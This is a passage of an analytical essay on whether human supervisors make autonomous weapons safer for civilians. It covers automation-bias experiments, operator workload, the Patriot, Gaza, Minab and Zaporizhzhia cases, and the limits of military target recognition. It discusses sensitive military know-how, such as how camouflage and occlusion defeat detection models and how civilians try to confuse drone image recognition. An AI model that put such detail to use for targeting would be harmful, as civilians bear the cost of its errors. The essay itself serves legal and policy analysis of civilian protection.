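A soldier who is worse than software at choosing targets can still be useful for checking its choices. For example, a soldier choosing targets alone might mistakenly attack 30 civilian vehicles, while software alone might attack 10. If the soldier could veto the software's choices and recognised four of its mistakes, together they would attack only six.

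Heller replies that some armies, particularly poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers outright, and he gives Ukraine as an example. He accepts that automation bias is a real danger in human-machine teams, but points out that it matters only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, people may cause harm by rejecting its advice, a problem called undertrust. He would therefore keep people in the loop only if the weapon cannot be trusted.

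This works for machines that are nearly always right or often wrong, but the software in the example is neither. It makes fewer mistakes than the soldier, and he can still see some of the ones it makes. If he trusted the software too little, he would refuse some attacks on real military vehicles, but, as with the drones hunting army trucks, the army would mostly just lose an opportunity.

A supervisor with only a veto could also make matters worse, because commanders might accept less reliable software if they expect somebody to check it. If the software then made 20 mistakes and the supervisor still caught four, the team would attack 16 civilian vehicles, compared with 10 for the better software alone. This is a stronger argument against nominal supervision than Flight 655 or the Kabul strike, though commanders could avoid the problem by requiring the same software standard with or without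 a supervisor.

Bo also objects that nobody can compare machine errors with human ones without good statistics on human error. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. He adds that training has limits for people too, because software can be trained on far more situations than a soldier can and no exercise can safely reproduce the fear of death.

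That is a fair response to anyone who demands perfect tests of machines alone, but shooting accuracy does not show how often soldiers choose the wrong person to shoot. Under Heller's own rule, the state has to prove that its weapon is at least as good, so missing human data should count against using it. A software fault can also recur in every copy, while one soldier's mistake does not automatically spread to other soldiers.

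### How far the argument reaches into towns

Even defenders of this view are cautious about places full of civilians. Heller thinks machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that doing so in close fighting in dense urban areas "may be decades from now – and perhaps never". Anderson and Waxman expected the first lawful systems to fight other machines or operate where there were few civilians. They wrote in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017) that no existing weapon could assess whether someone was a civilian when making its own targeting decision. Tests of newer software may change that assessment.

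Schmitt reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. He compares autonomous weapons with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. An army could lawfully use a Scud against troops in open desert, but firing one towards a city was unlawful because it could not reliably hit the military targets there. Likewise, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians might be lawful on the high seas, but it would be unlawful in itself if its makers designed it to attack people in cities.

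Heller is more optimistic about the rules a machine would have to follow. He argues that the laws of war mostly depend on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, so that soldiers can apply them without reading minds. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that critics misunderstand what the law requires, and that they also define autonomous weapons too broadly. But visible facts are least helpful in towns where fighters dress like everyone else. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

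Anderson and Waxman suggest that less supervision might help even in a town, because a faster attack leaves less time for civilians to walk into the area after somebody has identified the target. They cite the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in cities. NATO asked the United States for drones, which could stay overhead longer and shorten the process, but people still decided when the drones fired.

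## Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

A person who decides when a drone fires protects civilians only by noticing when the software has picked out the wrong car or house. Requiring supervisors' approval in towns saves lives with little drawback if they notice nearly every such mistake, but only adds delay and paperwork if they notice almost none. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and students. There is much less evidence from real targeting because armies seldom publish it.

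### How attention fails

Automation bias leads supervisors to make what *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls errors of commission and omission. Approving a strike on a delivery van because the screen labels it an army truck is an error of commission, while not looking for children because the software has marked none is an error of omission. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats such over-reliance, rather than autonomy itself, as the main risk of military AI.

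Better software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Suppose one program is wrong in 50 of 1,000 alerts and its supervisor catches half of the mistakes, so 25 get through. A better program is wrong in only 5, but its supervisor has learned to trust it and catches 1, so 4 get through. Civilians are still much safer with the better program. But commanders may assume the supervisor still catches half the mistakes, and so send the drones to a more crowded area.

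Attention also fades when nothing happens. During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed signals late in their watches, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial and press a key whenever it took a double step. He reported in 1948 that people were already missing more double steps after half an hour of a two-hour watch.

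People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The supervisor of a reliable weapon has long watches and few mistakes to find. The safety driver who was looking away from the road when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had the same two problems.

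Loss of skill is slower, so experiments that last 12 minutes cannot measure it. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away people's routine practice and leaves them the cases the machine cannot handle. Years of finding targets by hand may teach an analyst how a school differs from a barracks when seen from above, knowledge that an analyst who has only approved a program's suggestions may lack.

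### How many machines one person can watch

Even an alert and skilled supervisor can run out of time. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

systems per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must spend on the robot when it needs attention. Suppose a drone over open country can go 50 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it. While that drone flies alone, the supervisor can spend 10 seconds on each of five others, so one person can handle six.

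When a drone flies over a crowded market, people keep walking into its path, so each check goes out of date sooner. If that cuts neglect time to 10 seconds, the supervisor has time for only one other drone, and fan-out drops to two. A commander who moves six drones from the countryside to the market therefore needs three supervisors instead of one.

Even these figures are too high, because the supervisor of six drones would have no spare time. The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues noted that operators also lose time working out what each machine has been doing, and they added this to interaction time. In an experiment with US Navy personnel, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that performance suffered once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. The table applies both corrections, assuming that a supervisor needs 5 seconds to work out what a drone has been doing, and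 rounds down.

| Drones per supervisor | Open country | Crowded market |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 6 | 2 |
| With 5 seconds to get their bearings | 4 | 1 |
| With that delay, and busy at most 70% of the time | 3 | 1 |

The formula works best for machines that send requests for help. A drone that has misidentified a van as an army truck sends no request, so its supervisor has to find the mistake while handling requests from other drones.

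Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) found in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* that mistakes were hard to catch even with unarmed search drones. They showed recorded missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software. In one mission, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several things happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. This was an early design exercise rather than a controlled experiment, and professional operators might do better. But the students were only watching, and nobody's life depended on how fast they answered.

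### What the experiments measured

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgment when a machine disagrees. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight grey aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

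The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or on a projection screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3% of identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

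People also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its opinion contained no information. An officer who feels sure because the software agrees may therefore be relying on their own judgment alone.

These results do not show that soldiers would approve most of a weapon's mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to military procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. The participants also could not look at the marked image again. Accepting the machine's answer is fairly sensible for someone who half remembers a picture and believes the machine is better at the task. Participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the people as civilians, which is a small encouraging sign.

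In a larger experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by their wings and tails. Each person did five practice rounds and ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

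People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, changing their answers on its advice an estimated 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a supervisor trust AI more than no training would, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

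Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also had good reason to want help, because on average they had identified only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the public in 9.0%. But those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public after adjusting for other differences.

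Cadets also changed their answers more often with a well-tested adviser (8.5% of rounds) than with one still in testing (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. This is a modest good sign for military training, because something other than training might explain the difference between the groups. The cadets had volunteered for course credit and were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference.

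The study's figures on distrust are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting it. That apparently includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, and they may account for many of the rejections. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have excluded few.

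Neither aircraft experiment measured errors of omission, because participants gave an answer in every round whether or not the machine raised an alarm. For a supervisor with a veto, omission is the more important error, since the weapon attacks unless the supervisor notices a problem.

Advice can also affect how people weigh civilian lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then considered an imaginary war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. When the assistant recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimize total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the changes were not necessarily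 mistakes. But a program that recommended strikes in terms of total lives saved could influence an officer's judgment of proportionality even if it identified every target correctly.

Much of the difference between Holbrook's results and the West Point results comes from how the researchers counted. Part of it probably also comes from what people could check, since Holbrook's participants had only their memory, while the cadets could compare the wings on the screen with a guide. A supervisor who sees the same blurred picture as the software is closer to Holbrook's participants, even with a cadet's training.

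### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, although their crews could have held their fire. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and they fired.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the battery could not communicate properly with other units that might have known about the aircraft. The inquiry also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. The crew had trained to recognise threats in general but not false alarms.

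The second shootdown, on 2 April, began when radar interference created a false ballistic missile track on the screens, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. Headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The people in charge had kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard but misunderstood what would happen when they changed that.

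John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, led the Army's study of the human side of these accidents. He blamed the Army for automating the system without working out what the crew would still have to do. He also criticised training that consisted largely of routine drills and left crews trusting the computer too much. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Horowitz and Kahn, who cite his work, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that the Army's habit of relying on automatic settings made more likely.

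The crews also had little experience of how often alarms were false. The Defense Science Board noted in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties around some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Civilian traffic in a town creates the same problem. A program that rarely mistakes a van for an army truck may still make that mistake more often than it finds a real army truck if vans greatly outnumber army trucks.

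### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Patriot crews had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly took less time to approve strikes on people who were not attacking them at that moment. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said a sample check had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

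The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation by officers who say they were there.

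If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias is only part of the explanation. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 names would be wrong. Checking only for a male voice or face would not reveal that the system had confused one man with another, so even a perfectly attentive officer would miss that mistake. Better training would not help him much, because he would still need his commanders to give him more time and a different check to perform.

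### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In mid-October, the Pentagon had not released a report and said its investigation was still ongoing. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg.

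Those officials traced the mistake to outdated information. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

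AI's part in the strike is less clear than many headlines suggested. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, to combine intelligence and help plan attacks. The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people made the final decisions about what to strike.

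If the officials' account is right, this was an error of omission. Staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was current, though Maven may never have been able to detect an outdated record. A rule requiring human approval would also have allowed the strike, because people did approve it. The approval failed because nobody who gave it had seen the playground or knew that a colleague had.

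The pace probably made this more likely. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had longer than that for each target, because many people worked in parallel and could prepare some strikes beforehand. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time to finalise targets. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. A smaller staff has fewer people who might remember that the compound now has a school in it. Software makes staff cuts easier. Kahn and colleagues report that, in earlier use, Maven let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

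### Cross-checks, second reviewers and caps

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) studies accidents with Tesla's driver assistance, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences, and recommends changes to training, design and procedure. The evidence varies a good deal from one change to another, and most of it comes from outside the military.

The most direct proposal is to make the supervisor check something before the approve button works. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) suggests that a weapon's interface could require its user to confirm through other sources that no civilians are near the target, but he doesn't report a test of the idea. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-reliance on AI by making people think before they saw or accepted its advice.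 The participants were planning healthy meals, and they liked the most effective designs least, so soldiers under pressure might look for ways around such designs.

Asking people to form their own judgment before they see the machine's is probably not enough. Holbrook's participants chose an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed it when the robot gave a different one. They had no other source to check, which is why the important part of Holland Michel's proposal is that it requires other sources. In Minab, a recent satellite image might have been enough to reveal the mistake.

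Whether there is time for such a check depends on the target. Neither a Patriot crew with a minute to decide nor a drone pilot with an 8-second veto window has time to search an archive. Buildings don't move, which leaves more time to check them. If checking a recent image took two minutes, checking 1,000 buildings would take one person about 33 hours, or ten people a little over three hours. There seems to be no good reason to skip this check for fixed targets in towns.

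A second reviewer helps only if that person can notice something the first one missed. If each reviewer independently caught half of the mistakes, two would catch three quarters. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, however, pairs of people in a simulated flight task were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems that the machine failed to report. Several people watched the same video before the Kabul drone strike and reached the same wrong conclusion. A second officer in Minab who opened the same database would have found the same military site. The second reviewer should therefore use different information and, ideally, not know what the software or the first reviewer decided.

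Explanations from the software may help supervisors, but they take time to read. When Agrawal and Cleland-Huang saw how many students lost track, they changed their design to show a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter but draws attention away from mistakes the software makes with high confidence. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) similarly warns that displays meant to make AI understandable add complexity that can weaken human control.

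Training has mixed results. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. This is discouraging because supervisors with a veto mainly need to notice what the machine has not reported. Wolfe's group had more success with rare targets, which people found more easily after a short burst of practice in which targets were common and each answer received feedback. Armies could try something similar by inserting fake mistakes into a supervisor's queue, as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Commanders would also see how many mistakes each supervisor catches, which they otherwise learn only after an accident. Engineers would have to make sure that approving a fake target could never launch a real weapon.

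Limits on the number of systems per person have some of the best experimental support. Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, and performance and awareness dropped significantly with 16. They noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. A rule for towns should not copy these numbers, because the missiles needed little attention and the participants did not have to look for children. The market drones in the table would justify a limit of one per person. A sensible rule would therefore limit how busy a supervisor may be and assign each supervisor fewer drones as the streets fill up.

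A similar limit could apply to officers who approve targets proposed by software. If a proper review takes 10 minutes and a reviewer should be busy for no more than 70% of an eight-hour shift, each reviewer can check 33 targets per shift. An army that wanted to strike 1,000 targets in a day would need 31 such shifts. That is a small staff for such a campaign, but commanders would have to assign it before the war starts and stick to the limit when they are in a hurry.

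## Whether machines can tell civilians from targets

The fewer mistakes the software makes, the less reviewers have to catch. It can make two kinds of mistake. It may take a delivery van for an army truck, or it may correctly recognise an army truck but miss that soldiers are using it as an ambulance, which the law protects.

### Class and status

An object's class is the kind of thing it is, such as a truck, a tank or a person, and its legal status is whether the laws of war allow an attack on it. For a few classes, knowing the class is nearly enough to determine the legal status. A working enemy tank, for example, is a military objective wherever it is. But fighters, civilians and surrendering soldiers all belong to the class "person", so software that can only recognise a person gives almost no indication of whether an attack would be legal.

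A person's status also changes with what they do. A farmer who carries shells to a mortar crew during a battle loses his protection from attack while he does it and normally regains it when he stops, though he looks the same throughout. A uniform helps identify a target, but a soldier wearing one becomes protected when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

Sometimes the conduct that can make a civilian a lawful target is not visible from outside. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines when civilians who use AI for hacking are taking a direct part in hostilities. It compares someone who drafts attack tools with a language model, someone who approves each step of an automated attack, and someone who sets up an attack system and leaves it to run. Lawyers may well treat the three differently, but a drone's camera would show a person with a laptop in each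 case.

Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object an attacker is about to strike. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. For Sari, verification means gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked. When a weapon selects its own targets, people decide before launch which categories it may attack, and the weapon does much of the remaining verification.

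How well a weapon can tell civilian objects from military targets depends on what its sensor measures. The Harpy drone looks for the signals of enemy air-defence radars, and sending out such a signal is what makes something an air-defence radar. Sari contrasts it with a hypothetical weapon sent to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. He models it on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns from examples what its targets look like. The weapon would look for learned features that usually go with those vehicles but do not define them. A long tube on a tracked chassis is usually a gun, but it could be a drilling rig.

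The Red Cross holds that people must judge whether something is a lawful target, because the answer depends on context and values that no general description of a target can capture. Before launch, users would therefore have to satisfy themselves that everything the weapon might strike, anywhere in its area and at any time during its flight, will be a lawful target. Sari replies that nobody can classify a particular truck before the weapon has found it. If people had to make that judgment, he argues, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the Red Cross does not claim. He also finds nothing in Additional Protocol I that reserves target verification for people.

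Sari has the better argument about the text, but a law that lets a machine classify its target does not make the machine accurate, so his reading offers little reassurance to someone standing near the truck. Sari himself reports near-universal agreement that present AI cannot make the judgments proportionality requires. He also considers a rule like Anderson and Waxman's, under which the weapon would break off its attack whenever it found civilians at risk, but the weapon would still have to detect them.

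### Recognition in poor conditions

Most published tests measure how well a system identifies an object's class rather than its status, and even the results for class vary widely with the pictures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch institute TNO, describes a way to find patterns in an image model's mistakes. The researchers tested a publicly available model, with no extra training for the task, on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model correctly identified the type of vehicle, such as a truck or a self-propelled gun, in 81% of the pictures from one video, 88% from another and 45% from the third.

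Alblas and colleagues link the difference to video quality. An army that tested the model only on the two better videos would have badly overestimated its performance on the third, even though all three came from the same war. The test was also easier than a real search, because someone had already cut each vehicle out of the footage and the model's makers may have used the same public videos for training. However, the researchers were not trying to build the best possible classifier, and confusing two kinds of military vehicle is less dangerous to civilians than confusing a van with either of them.

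Finding people and vehicles at all can be even harder. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of detection software on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, where snow, rain and trees hid some of the people and vehicles. The footage had never been public, so none of the models could have trained on it. The best model's average precision approached 30%. Average precision rewards software for finding objects, raising few false alarms and placing its boxes accurately, so 30% does not mean that the model missed 70% of the people. It is still a low score, because the software only had to label objects "person" or "vehicle", with tanks and family cars in the same class.

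Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the models' results on views from the air but worsened them on views from the ground. Every model still had trouble with small objects seen from the air, which can include children. That is a problem for any weapon that relies on noticing civilians to break off an attack. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but a small drone can carry only a light computer, which limits the size of the model it can run.

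Liezenga and colleagues conclude that good performance still requires training on military footage. Armies have such footage, so their own systems probably perform better than these, though outsiders cannot check by how much. The advantage may shrink when an army moves to a town that looks different from those in its footage.

Camouflage makes vehicles hard to identify even at close range. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 pictures of vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage, most of them taken close up. The main difficulty is telling similar vehicles apart, because the covering hides the details that distinguish them. Tests of partly hidden vehicles often report accuracy only at fixed levels of cover, according to *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), so they don't show whether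 a model gets worse gradually or fails suddenly as cover increases. A model that fails suddenly could pass every test and then misidentify a van partly hidden by a market stall.

None of these studies measured how often software mistakes a civilian for a fighter. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, states flatly that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell the two apart in complex urban areas. It bases this on the plausible argument that machines lack real understanding of context, not on measurements. It also lists two of the drones used in Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop, so mistakes made with them would not show what a weapon does when it selects targets by itself.

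### Fifty targets among 10,000 people

A program's rare mistakes add up among people as they do among vans, because civilians in a town greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, including 50 fighters whom an army may attack. A program flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. These figures are hypothetical.

The program flags about 47 fighters, which is 95% of 50, and about 100 civilians, which is 1% of 9,950. Only 32% of its flags are right. In general:

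share of flags that are right = fighters flagged ÷ (fighters flagged + civilians flagged)

A reviewer who works independently of the program and rejects 80% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones would leave about 45 fighters and 20 civilians flagged. If the reviewer has time to check only a tenth of the flags, the review would remove just eight of the 100 civilians.

| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
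|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 47 | 100 | 32% |
| Reviewer checks every flag | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Reviewer checks a tenth of the flags | 47 | 92 | 34% |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this program as 99% accurate, since it classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly. A buyer planning to use it in a town needs to know what share of its flags are right, and in what population. On a stretch of front line where half of 10,000 people are fighters, the same program would flag 4,750 fighters and 50 civilians, so 99% of its flags would be right. GIGA ranks cities as harder for machines than front lines because fighters in cities mix with civilians. Fighters also make up a smaller share of the people in a city, so a larger share of the program's flags would be wrong there even if it recognised people equally well in both places.

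To get 95% of its flags right in the town, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 4,000, instead of one in 100. Repeated looks add more mistakes. At the one-in-100 rate, a drone that circles and looks at everybody ten times will wrongly flag about 950 civilians at least once, if the errors on each look are independent. The real number would probably be lower, since software that mistakes somebody's walking stick for a rifle may do so on every pass.

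Whether these shares are high enough depends partly on whose rules apply. According to Sari, Norway's military manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". The program falls short of the Norwegian standard both alone (32%) and with hurried reviews (34%). It meets that standard when every flag is reviewed (69%), but almost a third of the people it marks are still civilians, which few would call reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the military advantage and on the risk of a mistake.

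The full review spares 80 civilians, but the reviewer wrongly lets two or three fighters go. It takes one person about 25 hours at ten minutes per flag, so a commander in a hurry might have only a tenth of the flags reviewed. The 80% figure assumes that the reviewer has separate information and does not simply defer to the program.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear a block of flats, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

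The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. Three days earlier, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had written on Facebook that Russia was deploying an autonomous version on a large scale around the city (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). In August, Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the New York Times, for its investigation of the strike, that people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Once it was close, they said, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

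Several pieces of evidence support different parts of this account. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals, and investigators found cameras but no antennas on the drones they examined. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. Investigators also found Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia. Such a computer could be used for navigation alone, and this one held pictures of the terrain that let the drone find its way by landmarks.

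The strongest evidence that the drone selected its own target is its code. Ukrainian officials said the code in its unencrypted module showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

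Reporters could check only part of this. They saw two unexploded drones and photographed the modules inside, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. But the news site Meduza notes in *NYT* (2026) that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that experts had found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The claims about the code, and about how closely the fatal drone matched the intact ones, come from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. These claims may well be right, and the absence of radio signals fits them. Independent experts would still need to examine the module and its code to confirm them.

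The officials said Russia had been trying out these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres, but Kramer reports that why it chose these targets is unclear. Even if the officials are right, the published accounts do not establish whether the software had already picked out a tank when the drone hit the wall, or whether it could detect people at all. The city's defenders have acted on the theory about the tanks by propping plastic sheets around them at odd angles to confuse image recognition.

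Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukrainian quadcopters had already killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis that the V2U selected targets independently before the Molniya did, so earlier civilian deaths may have gone unrecorded.

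### What a supervisor could have changed

A person chose the petrol station and so decided to treat it as a military target. A petrol station is a civilian object unless, for example, an army is using it to fuel its vehicles, and none of these accounts reports that Russia had evidence of this. Even if the software correctly recognised a propane tank, the attack could still have been unlawful, and better recognition would only have helped the drone hit the tank.

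A supervisor with a radio link and a clear picture might have seen the block of flats in time and flown around it, but that might not have saved anyone, because the drone would then have continued towards tanks full of propane with people sheltering nearby. The three would have been safer only if the supervisor had noticed them, or the flats, and called off the attack, which somebody with orders to hit petrol stations might not have done. Requiring approval for each attack does little to protect civilians when the approver is willing to strike civilian objects.

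Supervision would also have put Russian drone pilots at risk, because pilots have become prime targets in this war. An autonomous drone does not need a pilot, which gives armies a strong reason to do without the link to a human operator, even if that link might help people on the ground.

Some experts cited by Kramer argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a camera and a computer, so its makers could in principle have programmed it to turn away when it detected people, much as Arkin proposed with his governor. That would have been a real advantage over a shell, provided the software could detect people crouching beside a wall and someone in Russia wanted the drone to spare them.

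A rule about targets would have worked earlier and without a radio link. The Red Cross has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, nobody could lawfully have sent this drone to a petrol station, even one fuelling army trucks. Outsiders could also have checked compliance from where the drone was heading and, if the code is what the officials say it is, from its target list.

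## Who answers for harm when supervision is thin

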